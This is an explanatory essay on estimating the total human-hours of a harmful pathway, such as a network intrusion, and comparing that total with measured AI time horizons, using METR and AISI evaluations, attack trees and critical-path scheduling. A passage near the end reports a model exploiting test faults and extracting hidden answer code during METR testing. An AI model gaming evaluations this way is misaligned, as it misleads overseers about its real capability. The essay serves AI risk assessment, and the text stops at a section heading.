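# Combining step times into a total for a harmful pathway, and judging from it whether AI could complete the pathway

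## What a pathway's total time is used for

A harmful pathway is an ordered set of steps that leads from a starting point to a harm. The pathway for a network intrusion might start with an outsider who has no access, go through phases such as gaining entry and moving between machines, and end with the theft of a company's data. Assessors of AI risk split pathways into steps because a single step is often small enough to estimate, and sometimes to test, when the whole pathway is not. Each step ends in a result that someone can check and pass on. Its step time is the working time a skilled human would need to complete it successfully.

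Human hours are a convenient unit for a pathway's total because they can measure steps as different as writing a program and searching a network for weaknesses. They are also convenient because, since 2025, evaluators have reported the ability of AI systems in the same unit. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which evaluators predict the AI will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They developed it partly with dangerous uses in mind, since many AI developers have promised to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities.

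Comparing a pathway of 70 human hours with an AI's time horizon of 40 hours is less direct than the shared unit makes it look. There is more than one way to total a pathway's hours, and a time horizon is a statistical estimate about one particular collection of tasks.

### How evaluators obtain a time horizon

METR starts from tasks that a program can score automatically. The 2025 collection held 170 of them, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and they ranged from one-second decisions to jobs of 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task (a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean). Each AI, equipped with tools, then attempted each task about eight times. The AIs failed more often on long tasks than on short ones,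 and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to that decline. Rearranged, their formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit supplies h and β for each AI. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon, while β governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives a task length of h divided by 4^(1/β). With β at 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

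The same reading works in principle for any success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon at rate q as the human time at which an AI's success curve has fallen to q. In practice, the available data limit which rates can be used. In a note of January 2026, METR estimated that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. No such collection existed. This is a problem for assessing pathways, because every step has to succeed and high reliability on each one therefore matters a good deal.

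A model can succeed consistently on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

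These timings are for skilled people who are new to the project. METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average but no prior knowledge of the project they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the engineers who maintained METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to resolve issues in it, and AI performance fitted the contractors' times better. An assessor who gets step times from someone who already knows the work may therefore get figures far too short to compare with a horizon.

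The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty for the AIs rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. A 20-minute task in that collection was therefore not much harder for an AI than a 3-minute one.

### What the hours in a horizon stand for

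An AI's time horizon is the amount of serial human labor (work done in sequence) that it can replace with a 50% success rate. The name can be misread as the length of time an AI can work alone, and METR wrote its January 2026 note largely to correct this and similar misreadings. An AI that succeeds at a task usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a 40-hour horizon could correspond to a run of a few hours. Running for a week also doesn't show that an AI has a one-week horizon.

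Adding up a pathway's hours ignores the difference between one long task and many short ones. METR's tasks are coherent units of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Debugging a complex system is one long task when each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

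None of the tasks behind the January note involved back-and-forth with a person, so METR saw no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets a manager's feedback on a three-year project, someone who works entirely independently, or both. METR also warned against delegating every task shorter than an AI's horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

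### Horizon figures in December 2026

METR published its newest figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. This is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), somewhat faster than the 131 days METR (2026) estimated in January for models since 2023.

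Faisal gives no error range for the work-week figure. The ranges on earlier estimates were wide and growing. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ranges were wide because there were too few tasks that the models could fail. Only 19 tasks in the collection exceeded eight hours, and Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

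The November update added tasks far longer than the old ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. That should raise the ceiling, but the human times in the new collection are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that a systematic error in human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is better established than the level, but judging a pathway depends on the level.

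The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a more specific measure for network intrusion. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on 80% horizons. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, and AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

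Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the latest models in AISI's series, came out well above that trend, but AISI cannot say precisely how far above. Its longest task is 12 hours, and only six tasks last eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. With almost no failures on the long tasks, there is little data to fit the point where success begins to fall, and the upper error bounds become very large. Without the token cap, success rates are so high that no horizon can be calculated. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the others. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that by 1 December 2026 two models had solved the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests longer attacks, so the lack of sufficiently hard tasks is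 probably an even greater problem now.

These collections probably understate the best models' ability by using low token caps and short tasks, but also overstate it because clean, automatically scored tasks are easier than much real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjustment, and nine at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it sets for employees. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work.

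The best figure to use for a pathway depends on its steps. A step resembles METR's and AISI's tasks if the AI can immediately test its own result, for example by running a program it wrote. The real-work figures are likely a better guide for steps that depend on judgment or unwritten knowledge.

### Three totals and three questions

Suppose a pathway has three steps, X, Y and Z, with step times of 30, 25 and 15 hours. X and Y are independent and can both start immediately, but Z depends on the results of both. A person can inspect and correct those results before Z begins, but cannot take part while a step is under way.

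Total labor is the sum of all step times, here 70 hours. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest, and it determines the earliest possible finish. Here it is X followed by Z, which takes 45 hours, compared with 40 for Y followed by Z. The longest unattended stretch is the longest run of dependent work that must be done without a human taking part or correcting it. Here it is X alone, which takes 30 hours.

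The three figures always fall in the same order:

longest unattended stretch ≤ critical path ≤ total labor

The longest unattended stretch cannot exceed the critical path, because any unattended stretch is all or part of a chain of dependent steps, and the critical path is the longest such chain. The two are equal if no person can step in anywhere along the critical path. In the toy case, preventing the check before Z would raise the longest unattended stretch from 30 hours to 45. The critical path cannot exceed total labor, because total labor counts every step and the critical path counts only the steps on it. These two are equal if every step depends on the one before. Both limits hold when all three figures are in human hours and no step has to be repeated. Step times leave out the hours spent on retries, so if only one of two figures includes those hours, the one that should be smaller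 can come out larger.

Total labor measures how much work the pathway takes, which here is 70 hours of skilled work, whether one person does it all or several share it. The critical path determines how soon the pathway could be finished. Two people working in parallel could finish in 45 hours, and adding a third would not shorten that time. An AI that works several times faster than a person would finish in fewer hours, but it also could not start Z until X was done.

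An assessor cannot tell from any of these totals whether an AI could complete the pathway. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the longest unattended stretch is shorter than the horizon and the other two totals are longer, so the verdict depends on which total the assessor picks. The unattended stretch is the most comparable to a horizon, because both concern connected work done without help. But an error of the size ErnestScribbler considered would put the true horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours, a range that includes all three totals. At 80% reliability, the horizon would be perhaps 7 to 10 hours, which is shorter than all three.

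Even if the 40 hours were exact, falling inside the horizon would be only weak evidence of success. With β at 1, the fitted curve gives the AI a 57% chance on a typical 30-hour task. That chance covers only X, and Y and Z must also succeed. Estimating the chance of completing the whole pathway requires a further assumption, such as the half-life model, in which the AI's risk of failure is the same for every human-hour of a task.

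## Laying out the steps and their order

Before an assessor can total a pathway's hours, they need a list of its steps and a record of which steps must finish before others can start. An error in either carries through to every later figure. Project managers do the same work when they schedule building a house or a software system, and GAO, the US government's audit office, gives detailed rules for it in its *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015). Security researchers instead use attack trees, which are better at showing alternative routes.

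### Where a step begins and ends

A step begins when everything it needs from earlier steps is ready, and it ends with a checkable result. GAO similarly defines its smallest unit of work as a measurable piece of effort that yields a discrete product. It advises planners to split work only as far as needed to identify the hand-offs. A practical test is whether another skilled person could carry on from the result alone. If they would first have to repeat much of the work to understand the result, the work has been split in the wrong place.

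Steps that are too long can hide work that could overlap. In one of GAO's examples, a builder spends four days installing a house's doors and windows and then fits the exterior siding. The siding can start once the doors and windows on the east and west sides are in, so GAO splits the installation into two activities of two days each, and the siding waits only for the first. A step in a pathway can be split the same way when a later step needs only part of its result. If the split also lets a person inspect and correct that part, it may shorten the longest unattended stretch.

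Each step needs its own estimate, so a pathway can be split too finely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) rejects attack trees partly because experts might be unable to supply all the estimates that a tree needs. Instead, it uses as steps the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behavior. A tactic is a broad category, such as moving between machines, and may occur several times in one attack. Experts give a single joint probability of success for all its occurrences. An assessor who wants step times from such a list has to establish whether an expert's time estimate covers one occurrence or all of them. A tactic that occurs both early and late needs a separate entry for each occurrence because it has no single place in the order.

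Some work, such as management and oversight, has no result of its own and lasts as long as the work it supports. GAO includes such work in a schedule but keeps it off the critical path. In a pathway, its hours should count toward total labor, but no step should have to wait for it.

### The eight-step example

The rest of the analysis uses an invented pathway with eight steps. A person does step F and an AI does the others.

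| Step | Step time (human hours) | Waits for | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | nothing | AI |
| B | 6 | A | AI |
| C | 30 | A | AI |
| D | 4 | B | AI |
| E | 12 | C and D | AI |
| F | 40 | nothing | human |
| G | 8 | E and F | AI |
| H | 2 | G | AI |

The third column needs only the immediate predecessors. E also waits for A and B, but the table already implies this, because D waits for B and B waits for A. GAO advises removing such redundant links. It also recommends a single start and a single finish for every schedule. Here A and F can both begin immediately, so the start is a marker with no duration before them, and the finish is the end of H. All other steps should have at least one step before them and one after. One with nothing after it is either unnecessary or missing a link.

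The column defines a partial order, which fixes the order of some pairs of steps and leaves others free. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) uses a ≺ b to mean that step a must be complete before step b starts. In the example, A ≺ B and A ≺ C, but neither B ≺ C nor C ≺ B, so after A an attacker can do B first, C first or both at the same time.

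An assessor should record a link between two steps only where the later one needs the earlier one. GAO distinguishes an order the work imposes, such as pouring concrete before curing it, from an order managers choose because they have too few people. A lone human attacker might always do step B before step C just because one person can't do both at once. Several copies of an AI could do them at the same time, so a link from B to C would make the pathway look slower than it is.

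### OR, AND and SAND links

The table shows only one way to reach the harm, but many pathways have several. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularized a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it on branches below. In its example, an attacker who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, but other branches represent things the attacker must all do to reach the goal.

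Later authors added a link for order. The three kinds are:

- **OR:** any one of the linked steps suffices.
- **AND:** all the linked steps are necessary, in any order or at the same time.
- **SAND** (sequential AND): all the linked steps are necessary, and each must finish before the next starts.

A link can join groups of steps as well as single ones. In this notation the eight-step example becomes

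SAND( AND( SAND( A, AND( SAND(B, D), C ), E ), F ), G, H )

Reading from the inside out, D follows B, and that pair can run alongside C. B, C and D all come after A and before E. F can run alongside A through E, and then G and H follow in turn. The example has no OR because it has no alternative routes.

A table can record some orders that a tree cannot express with AND and SAND unless it lists a step twice. For example, if C had to wait for both A and F, while B still waited only for A, the table would need only one more letter, but the tree would have to repeat a step.

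Labelling steps as parallel or sequential can affect the total as much as the step times do. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) works through a tree with two routes to one goal. The first has three steps in sequence, taking 3, 5 and 7 units of time, and the second has two steps that can run in parallel, taking 8 and 9. The paper finds the minimum attack time by taking the smallest value at an OR (alternative routes), the largest at an AND (parallel steps) and the sum at a SAND (sequential steps). This gives 15 for the first route, 9 for the second and 9 overall. If an assessor marked the two parallel steps as sequential, the second route would take 17, the overall minimum would rise to 15, and the first route would wrongly appear faster.

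In the eight-step example, mistakes involving step E have similar effects. The table below gives the earliest hour E could start, assuming steps run in parallel wherever they can.

| How the assessor labels the links | E can start at hour |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 40 |
| C has to wait for D (an AND marked as SAND) | 50 |
| B and C need not wait for A (a SAND marked as AND) | 30 |
| C and D are alternatives (an AND marked as OR) | 20 |

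The last error is the most serious because it halves the estimated time before E can start and makes C, the longest of the AI's steps, look optional.

These errors are easy to make when using someone else's tree, because authors disagree about what AND means. Most of the literature treats the parts of an AND as unordered, but Qin and Lee, quoted by Jhawar and colleagues, hold that they always have an implicit sequence. An assessor should find out which convention a tree follows before taking any times from it.

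Links can also contradict each other. Budde and Stoelinga's *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) excluded any tree whose SAND links set conflicting orders. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues later found this too strict, because P may come before Q in one route and after it in another. The orders conflict only if both apply within the same route.

How steps are linked affects probabilities as well as times. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) joins the phases of a network attack with AND, so failure in any phase stops the attack. Multiplying the estimated chances for each phase gives a 0.084 chance of completing one such attack. Evidence on the complete attack, for an AI at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, gives 0.60. The paper leaves the reason for this sevenfold gap as an open question. The estimates for the phases may be too low, but a layout that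 requires phases an attacker can skip would also lower the result. A layout is therefore worth checking against records of complete attacks where they exist.

### Common mistakes

**Counting both of two alternative routes.** Suppose there were a second way to obtain C's result, taking 45 hours. The pathway would then need either 30 or 45 hours for that result, but a spreadsheet that sums every row would include 75. The safest approach is to make a separate table for each route. Jhawar and colleagues show that this loses nothing, since any tree with OR links is equivalent to a list of complete routes. But ten independent choices between two options produce 1,024 routes, so an assessor would have to concentrate on the most plausible. The slower routes are worth keeping on file, because the route that is quickest for a human may not be the one on which an AI is most likely to succeed. An attacker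 who tries one route, fails and switches to the other spends time on both, but those extra hours are retries and do not belong in the step times.

**Omitting steps that nobody has timed.** A blank in the time column has the same effect on the total as a zero. GAO warns that when activities are missing, no one can be sure that the rest are in the right order or that the critical path is valid. In one of its cases, the schedule behind a 2012 investment decision on a US military accounting system covered only the first three of six releases in the system's first phase, and nothing in its second. The program office later produced a roadmap with a date for full deployment, but no schedule to support it. The steps most likely to be missing from a pathway are perhaps those done by someone other than the AI, like F in the example. GAO recommends listing outside suppliers' work as separate activities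 if it could delay the project.

If a step has not been timed, a rough range is better than no estimate. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that an analyst with lower and upper bounds for each step can calculate the result once with all the lower bounds and once with all the upper bounds, and the true result will lie between the two. Suppose D had not been timed and experts could say only that it takes between 4 and 30 hours. Total labor would be uncertain by 26 hours, but the earliest start for E would vary only from hour 40 to hour 46, because D delays E only if it takes more than 24 hours. Whether D is worth estimating more carefully therefore depends on which total the assessor needs.

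**A step shared by several chains should be counted only once in the total.** Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example in which an attacker needs two results. One step, at a cost of 2, provides both. The alternatives cost 3 for the first result and 4 for the second. The cheapest attack costs 2, but a method that works up the tree branch by branch counts the shared step in each branch and gets 4. An assessor would make the same error in the eight-step example by writing out each chain and adding up the chains. A and E each appear in two chains, and G and H each appear in three, so the sum would be 42 hours too high. Finding the longest chain avoids this error, because each chain contains a shared step only once. Distinct names make duplicates easier to spot. GAO recommends naming each activity with a verb and a specific object, and shows how little a schedule conveys when four different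 activities are all called "Inspect". If the attacker has to do the same kind of work twice, for example on two different machines, it counts as two steps.

Step times measure work, so waiting time should have its own column. GAO's example of a wait is concrete curing, which delays the next activity without taking any effort. In a pathway, a two-day wait for a delivery would not add to total labor or make any step harder for an AI, but it could postpone the finish.

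Figures for real attacks often measure elapsed time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "time horizon" for the whole period over which someone pursues a harmful goal, including preparation. For network intrusions, it draws on dwell time, the number of days an attacker is inside a system before the defenders notice. An attacker could be inside for ten days but work for only a few hours. Neither the whole period nor the dwell time can therefore serve as a step time or be compared with the time horizons that METR and AISI report.

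It is better to ask experts for step times in hours and to use hours throughout, because days and weeks are ambiguous. An activity that starts on a Thursday and ends the following Tuesday takes four working days but spans six calendar days. GAO estimates that roughly 60 to 80% of an eight-hour day is productive, so an expert who says a step takes "a week" may mean 24 to 32 hours of actual work.

The number of workers matters too. If two painters each work two eight-hour days, the job counts as 32 hours in total labor but 16 working hours on the critical path, because they work at the same time. In the eight-step example, one worker does each step, so the two figures are the same and a single column of times is enough.

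## Adding up all the step times

Total labor is the easiest of the three totals to calculate, because the order of the steps makes no difference to it. For the eight-step example it is

10 + 6 + 30 + 4 + 12 + 40 + 8 + 2 = 112 hours

The AI does 72 of these hours, and the person who does step F works the other 40.

Since the sum measures work, it can be used to estimate cost and staffing. At $100 an hour, an all-human team would cost $11,200. One person with 24 to 32 productive hours a week would need three and a half to five weeks. An attacker with the AI needs only 40 hours of skilled human work, about 36% of the total, which could make the pathway feasible for people who could never have hired the full team.

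Subtracting all 72 hours overstates the saving, because people spend time managing the AI. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) lists prompting, waiting for results and checking output among the hours to measure before converting a horizon into a speedup. Halving the number of interventions may not halve this work, since the remaining failures are probably more complex and take longer to fix. If the attacker spent one hour supervising the AI for every eight hours of work it replaced, the human labor would be 49 hours instead of 40. The 72 hours also don't measure the AI's running time or cost.

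### Why typical times do not add

Times for skilled work are usually skewed. A job that typically takes 10 hours can easily run 20 hours over, but it can't run more than 10 hours under. A few slow attempts pull the ordinary (arithmetic) mean above the typical time. METR's task lengths are geometric means of successful attempts, and METR estimated in a January note that arithmetic means would be about 25% higher.

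Suppose half of all skilled workers need 5 hours for a certain step and the other half need 20. The geometric mean is √(5 × 20) = 10 hours and the arithmetic mean is 12.5 hours, so the gap happens to be 25% again. Now suppose a pathway has two such steps, each done by a different worker picked at random.

| Workers | Total hours | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 10 | 25% |
| One fast, one slow | 25 | 50% |
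| Both slow | 40 | 25% |

Adding the two typical times gives 20 hours, but the expected total is 25, and the actual total exceeds 20 three times out of four. With more steps, the sum of the typical times is even more likely to be too low. For eight such steps, the typical times add up to 80 hours, but the expected total is 100, and the actual total exceeds 80 about 86% of the time.

Slow workers cause this because they overshoot the typical time by 10 hours, while fast ones undershoot it by only 5. Arithmetic means already include that imbalance, and they always add exactly:

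E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y]

Here E stands for the expected value, and the rule holds even if the two times are related. No such rule exists for medians or geometric means. If the step times in the eight-step example are geometric means, and the 25% gap applies to every step, the expected total labor is 140 hours, of which the AI replaces 90. An attacker who planned for 112 hours would need 28 more on average.

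Typical times do add up in the special case where a single worker does every step and is equally fast or slow throughout. In the two-step example, the total would then be either 10 or 40 hours, with a geometric mean of 20. The expected total would still be 25, so someone estimating cost would need the arithmetic means.

The geometric mean is better for comparing a step with a time horizon, because METR calculated its horizons from geometric means. An assessor may therefore need two times for each step, a typical time (the geometric mean) to compare with horizons and an average time to estimate labor and cost. Experts who say how long a step "usually" takes are probably giving the typical time.

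Failed attempts can bias both figures. METR left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. According to Epoch AI, people's success rate in METR's original study fell from nearly 100% on four-second tasks to about 50% on one-hour tasks. Some of those who failed lacked the expertise, and others got bored or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on. If slow workers are more likely to quit, the remaining times are too short. In the example above, if half of the workers who need 20 hours gave up, the successful attempts would average 10 hours instead of 12.5. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make the hardest steps look shorter than they are. The available data could not settle whether this happened.

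### Does a year of labor require a one-year horizon?

In November 2025 Nikola Jurkovic, who later worked with Kinniment and colleagues on METR's November 2026 update, used total labor to argue that AI was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe within six months. By a catastrophe he meant at least 100 million deaths. His argument ran as follows:

1. Causing a catastrophe would take at least one work-year of skilled human labor, or 2,000 hours. Jurkovic thought the real figure was probably many decades or even centuries, and chose one year as a lower bound.
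2. An AI would therefore need a time horizon of at least 2,000 hours.
3. The best AIs had horizons of about 2 hours, which was 1,000 times too short.
4. Horizons were doubling about every six months. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or about five years, so reaching 2,000 hours within six months would require progress ten times faster.

He then considered whether a breakthrough could speed things up that much. He estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had advanced progress by 9 to 15 months, so it would take about five such breakthroughs in six months. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes, had probably advanced one narrow field by at least five years. A similar leap in programming might let AI automate its own development, though he thought even that would probably take more than six months to produce a one-year horizon. Allowing for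 things he had not thought of, he put the chance of a one-year horizon within six months at around 3%.

Jurkovic considered only AIs acting on their own and excluded misuse. His threshold therefore doesn't apply to a pathway like the eight-step example, in which a person does one of the steps and could also plan the work or correct the AI's results.

A commenter agreed that a catastrophe was unlikely in that period and would take more than a year of labor, but rejected the second step of the argument. AIs could already do some tasks that would take a person more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction. At 1,000 words an hour, that would take a million hours, or 500 work-years, but it doesn't show that AIs have a 500-year horizon. The commenter argued that the relevant measure is the hardest or longest part of the job that nobody can break down further. The commenter doubted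 that causing a catastrophe involved any irreducible part a year long, or even that such tasks existed. An AI that could reliably do one-month tasks might be no more limited by task length than people are.

The commenter's logic is right. The longest stretch of connected work can be much shorter than the total labor, so a minimum for the total does not set a minimum for the longest stretch. The eight-step example takes 112 hours in total, but none of the AI's steps takes more than 30.

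Jurkovic's threshold could still be about right, because his estimate of the labor was deliberately low. If a catastrophe took 50 work-years, a part that couldn't be divided would take a year even if it were only 2% of the work. An AI acting alone would also have to divide the work and combine the results itself. Epoch AI takes the idea of splitting long work into short tasks to an extreme, where an AI that can do every one-second task can do any job because every job consists of seconds. It calls this absurd, because the pieces depend on context from one another and it is hard to tell which piece caused a bad result. Both problems would arise in writing a billion-word novel with a consistent plot, but not in writing a billion words of unrelated short stories.

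Neither side had evidence of how long the largest irreducible part would be. There was none in METR's tests, because none of the roughly 230 tasks METR (2026) described in March 2026 took more than 30 hours. Forecasters have the same difficulty estimating the horizon an AI would need before a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Four months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon would correspond to that ability, or whether any finite horizon would.

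Jurkovic's conclusion about the following six months held up, but horizons have grown much faster than he assumed. The work-week horizon that Faisal reports for November 2026 is about 1/50 of 2,000 hours, up from 1/1,000 a year earlier. Doubling every six months would have brought it only to 1/250. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would reach 2,000 hours in about 20 months, or by the summer of 2028.

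That date is very uncertain, partly because METR changed its tasks during the year and partly because models sometimes cheat on them. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

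| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | Factor short of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 177 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 28 |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | less than 8 |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. With the attempts discarded, the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, which includes Jurkovic's threshold of 2,000 hours. The shortfall is far larger on real work. Naam's comparison gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, and the threshold is 7,500 times as long. However, that figure is an 80% horizon, which is stricter than the one Jurkovic used.

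### When a large total is a warning

A large total doesn't prevent AI from completing work that is repetitive and easy to divide. METR gives the example of searching for a few particular facts in 10 million words of text. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 670 hours to read it. A thousand copies of an AI could each take 10,000 words, which is 40 minutes of human reading, and anyone could quickly check the passages they found. Ten times as much text would multiply the total by ten without making any single copy's task harder.

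Dividing work helps more at some lengths than at others, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty changes little with length for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Splitting a 5-hour step into ten half-hour pieces could make it a good deal easier. Splitting each of those into ten 3-minute pieces would probably help little more, and would create many more hand-offs where context could be lost. If every piece has to succeed, having many pieces can make the chance of finishing low even when each one is easy.

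Evidence from paid work also suggests that the hours a task takes a person are a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's January note cites SWE-Lancer, a collection of priced software jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. The note doesn't explain why, but perhaps some of the expensive jobs were mostly routine work.

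A large total is a reason to doubt that AI could complete the pathway when each hour of work builds on earlier ones and errors stay hidden until the end. Suppose a 100-hour job has ten equal parts. If a reliable test follows each part, the job is roughly ten 10-hour tasks. Without those tests, a mistake in the first part could spoil the other 90 hours of work, and the AI would struggle to trace a bad result to its cause. The job is then much closer to a single 100-hour task, so it is reasonable to compare the total with an AI's time horizon.

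AIs are also weaker at work that is hard to check. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding good results, which is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR has only a few such tasks, so the pace of improvement is hard to predict.

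In the eight-step example, the 30 hours of step C could be spent on a search split among many copies of the AI, with each result easy to confirm, or on a single design whose faults appear only when step E uses it. Total labor is 112 hours either way, but the second version is much harder for an AI. An assessor could record the difference by adding two columns to the table of steps, one for whether the work can be divided and one for how soon an error would show.

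## Finding the critical path

Unlike total labor, the earliest possible finish depends on the order of the steps, because some can overlap and others have to wait. In the eight-step example, an assessor can find it by writing out every chain from start to finish:

- A-C-E-G-H takes 10 + 30 + 12 + 8 + 2 = 62 hours.
- F-G-H takes 40 + 8 + 2 = 50 hours.
- A-B-D-E-G-H takes 10 + 6 + 4 + 12 + 8 + 2 = 42 hours.

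The first chain is the longest, so it is the critical path, and the pathway cannot finish before hour 62. Listing every chain becomes impractical in larger pathways. If the work splits in two and rejoins twenty times in a row, there are more than a million chains. Project planners instead go through the list of steps twice, once forward and once backward.

### The forward and backward passes

The forward pass gives the earliest time each step can start. A and F don't depend on any other step, so they start at hour 0. Every other step starts when the last of the steps it depends on has finished. E depends on C, which finishes at hour 40, and D, which finishes at hour 20, so E starts at hour 40. G depends on E, which finishes at hour 52, and F, which finishes at hour 40, so G starts at hour 52. H then finishes at hour 62.

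The backward pass starts at hour 62 and finds the latest time each step can finish without delaying the end. H must start by hour 60, so G must finish by then and start by hour 52. E and F must therefore finish by hour 52. When several steps depend on the same earlier step, it must finish in time for the one with the earliest deadline to start. B could start as late as hour 30, but C must start by hour 10, so A must finish by hour 10.

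A step's slack is its latest start minus its earliest start.

| Step | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 16 | 30 | 36 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 16 | 20 | 36 | 40 | 20 |
| E | 40 | 52 | 40 | 52 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 40 | 12 | 52 | 12 |
| G | 52 | 60 | 52 | 60 | 0 |
| H | 60 | 62 | 60 | 62 | 0 |

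The steps with no slack form the critical path. A delay to any of them delays the finish by the same amount, while F can run up to 12 hours late without delaying it. Slack only allows for lateness, though, so a failure at F would still stop the pathway.

B and D share 20 hours of slack, so if B runs 15 hours late, D has only 5 left. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, call the figure in the table "total float" and distinguish it from "free float", the delay a step can absorb without holding up the next one. D has 20 hours of free float, while B has none because D can start as soon as B is done.

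Slack also limits how much time an attacker can save by speeding up a single step. Cutting C from 30 hours to 18 moves the finish from hour 62 to hour 50. Cutting C further saves no more time, because the chain F-G-H also takes 50 hours. Every hour cut from G makes the finish an hour earlier, since all three chains include it.

### Origins in construction and missile development

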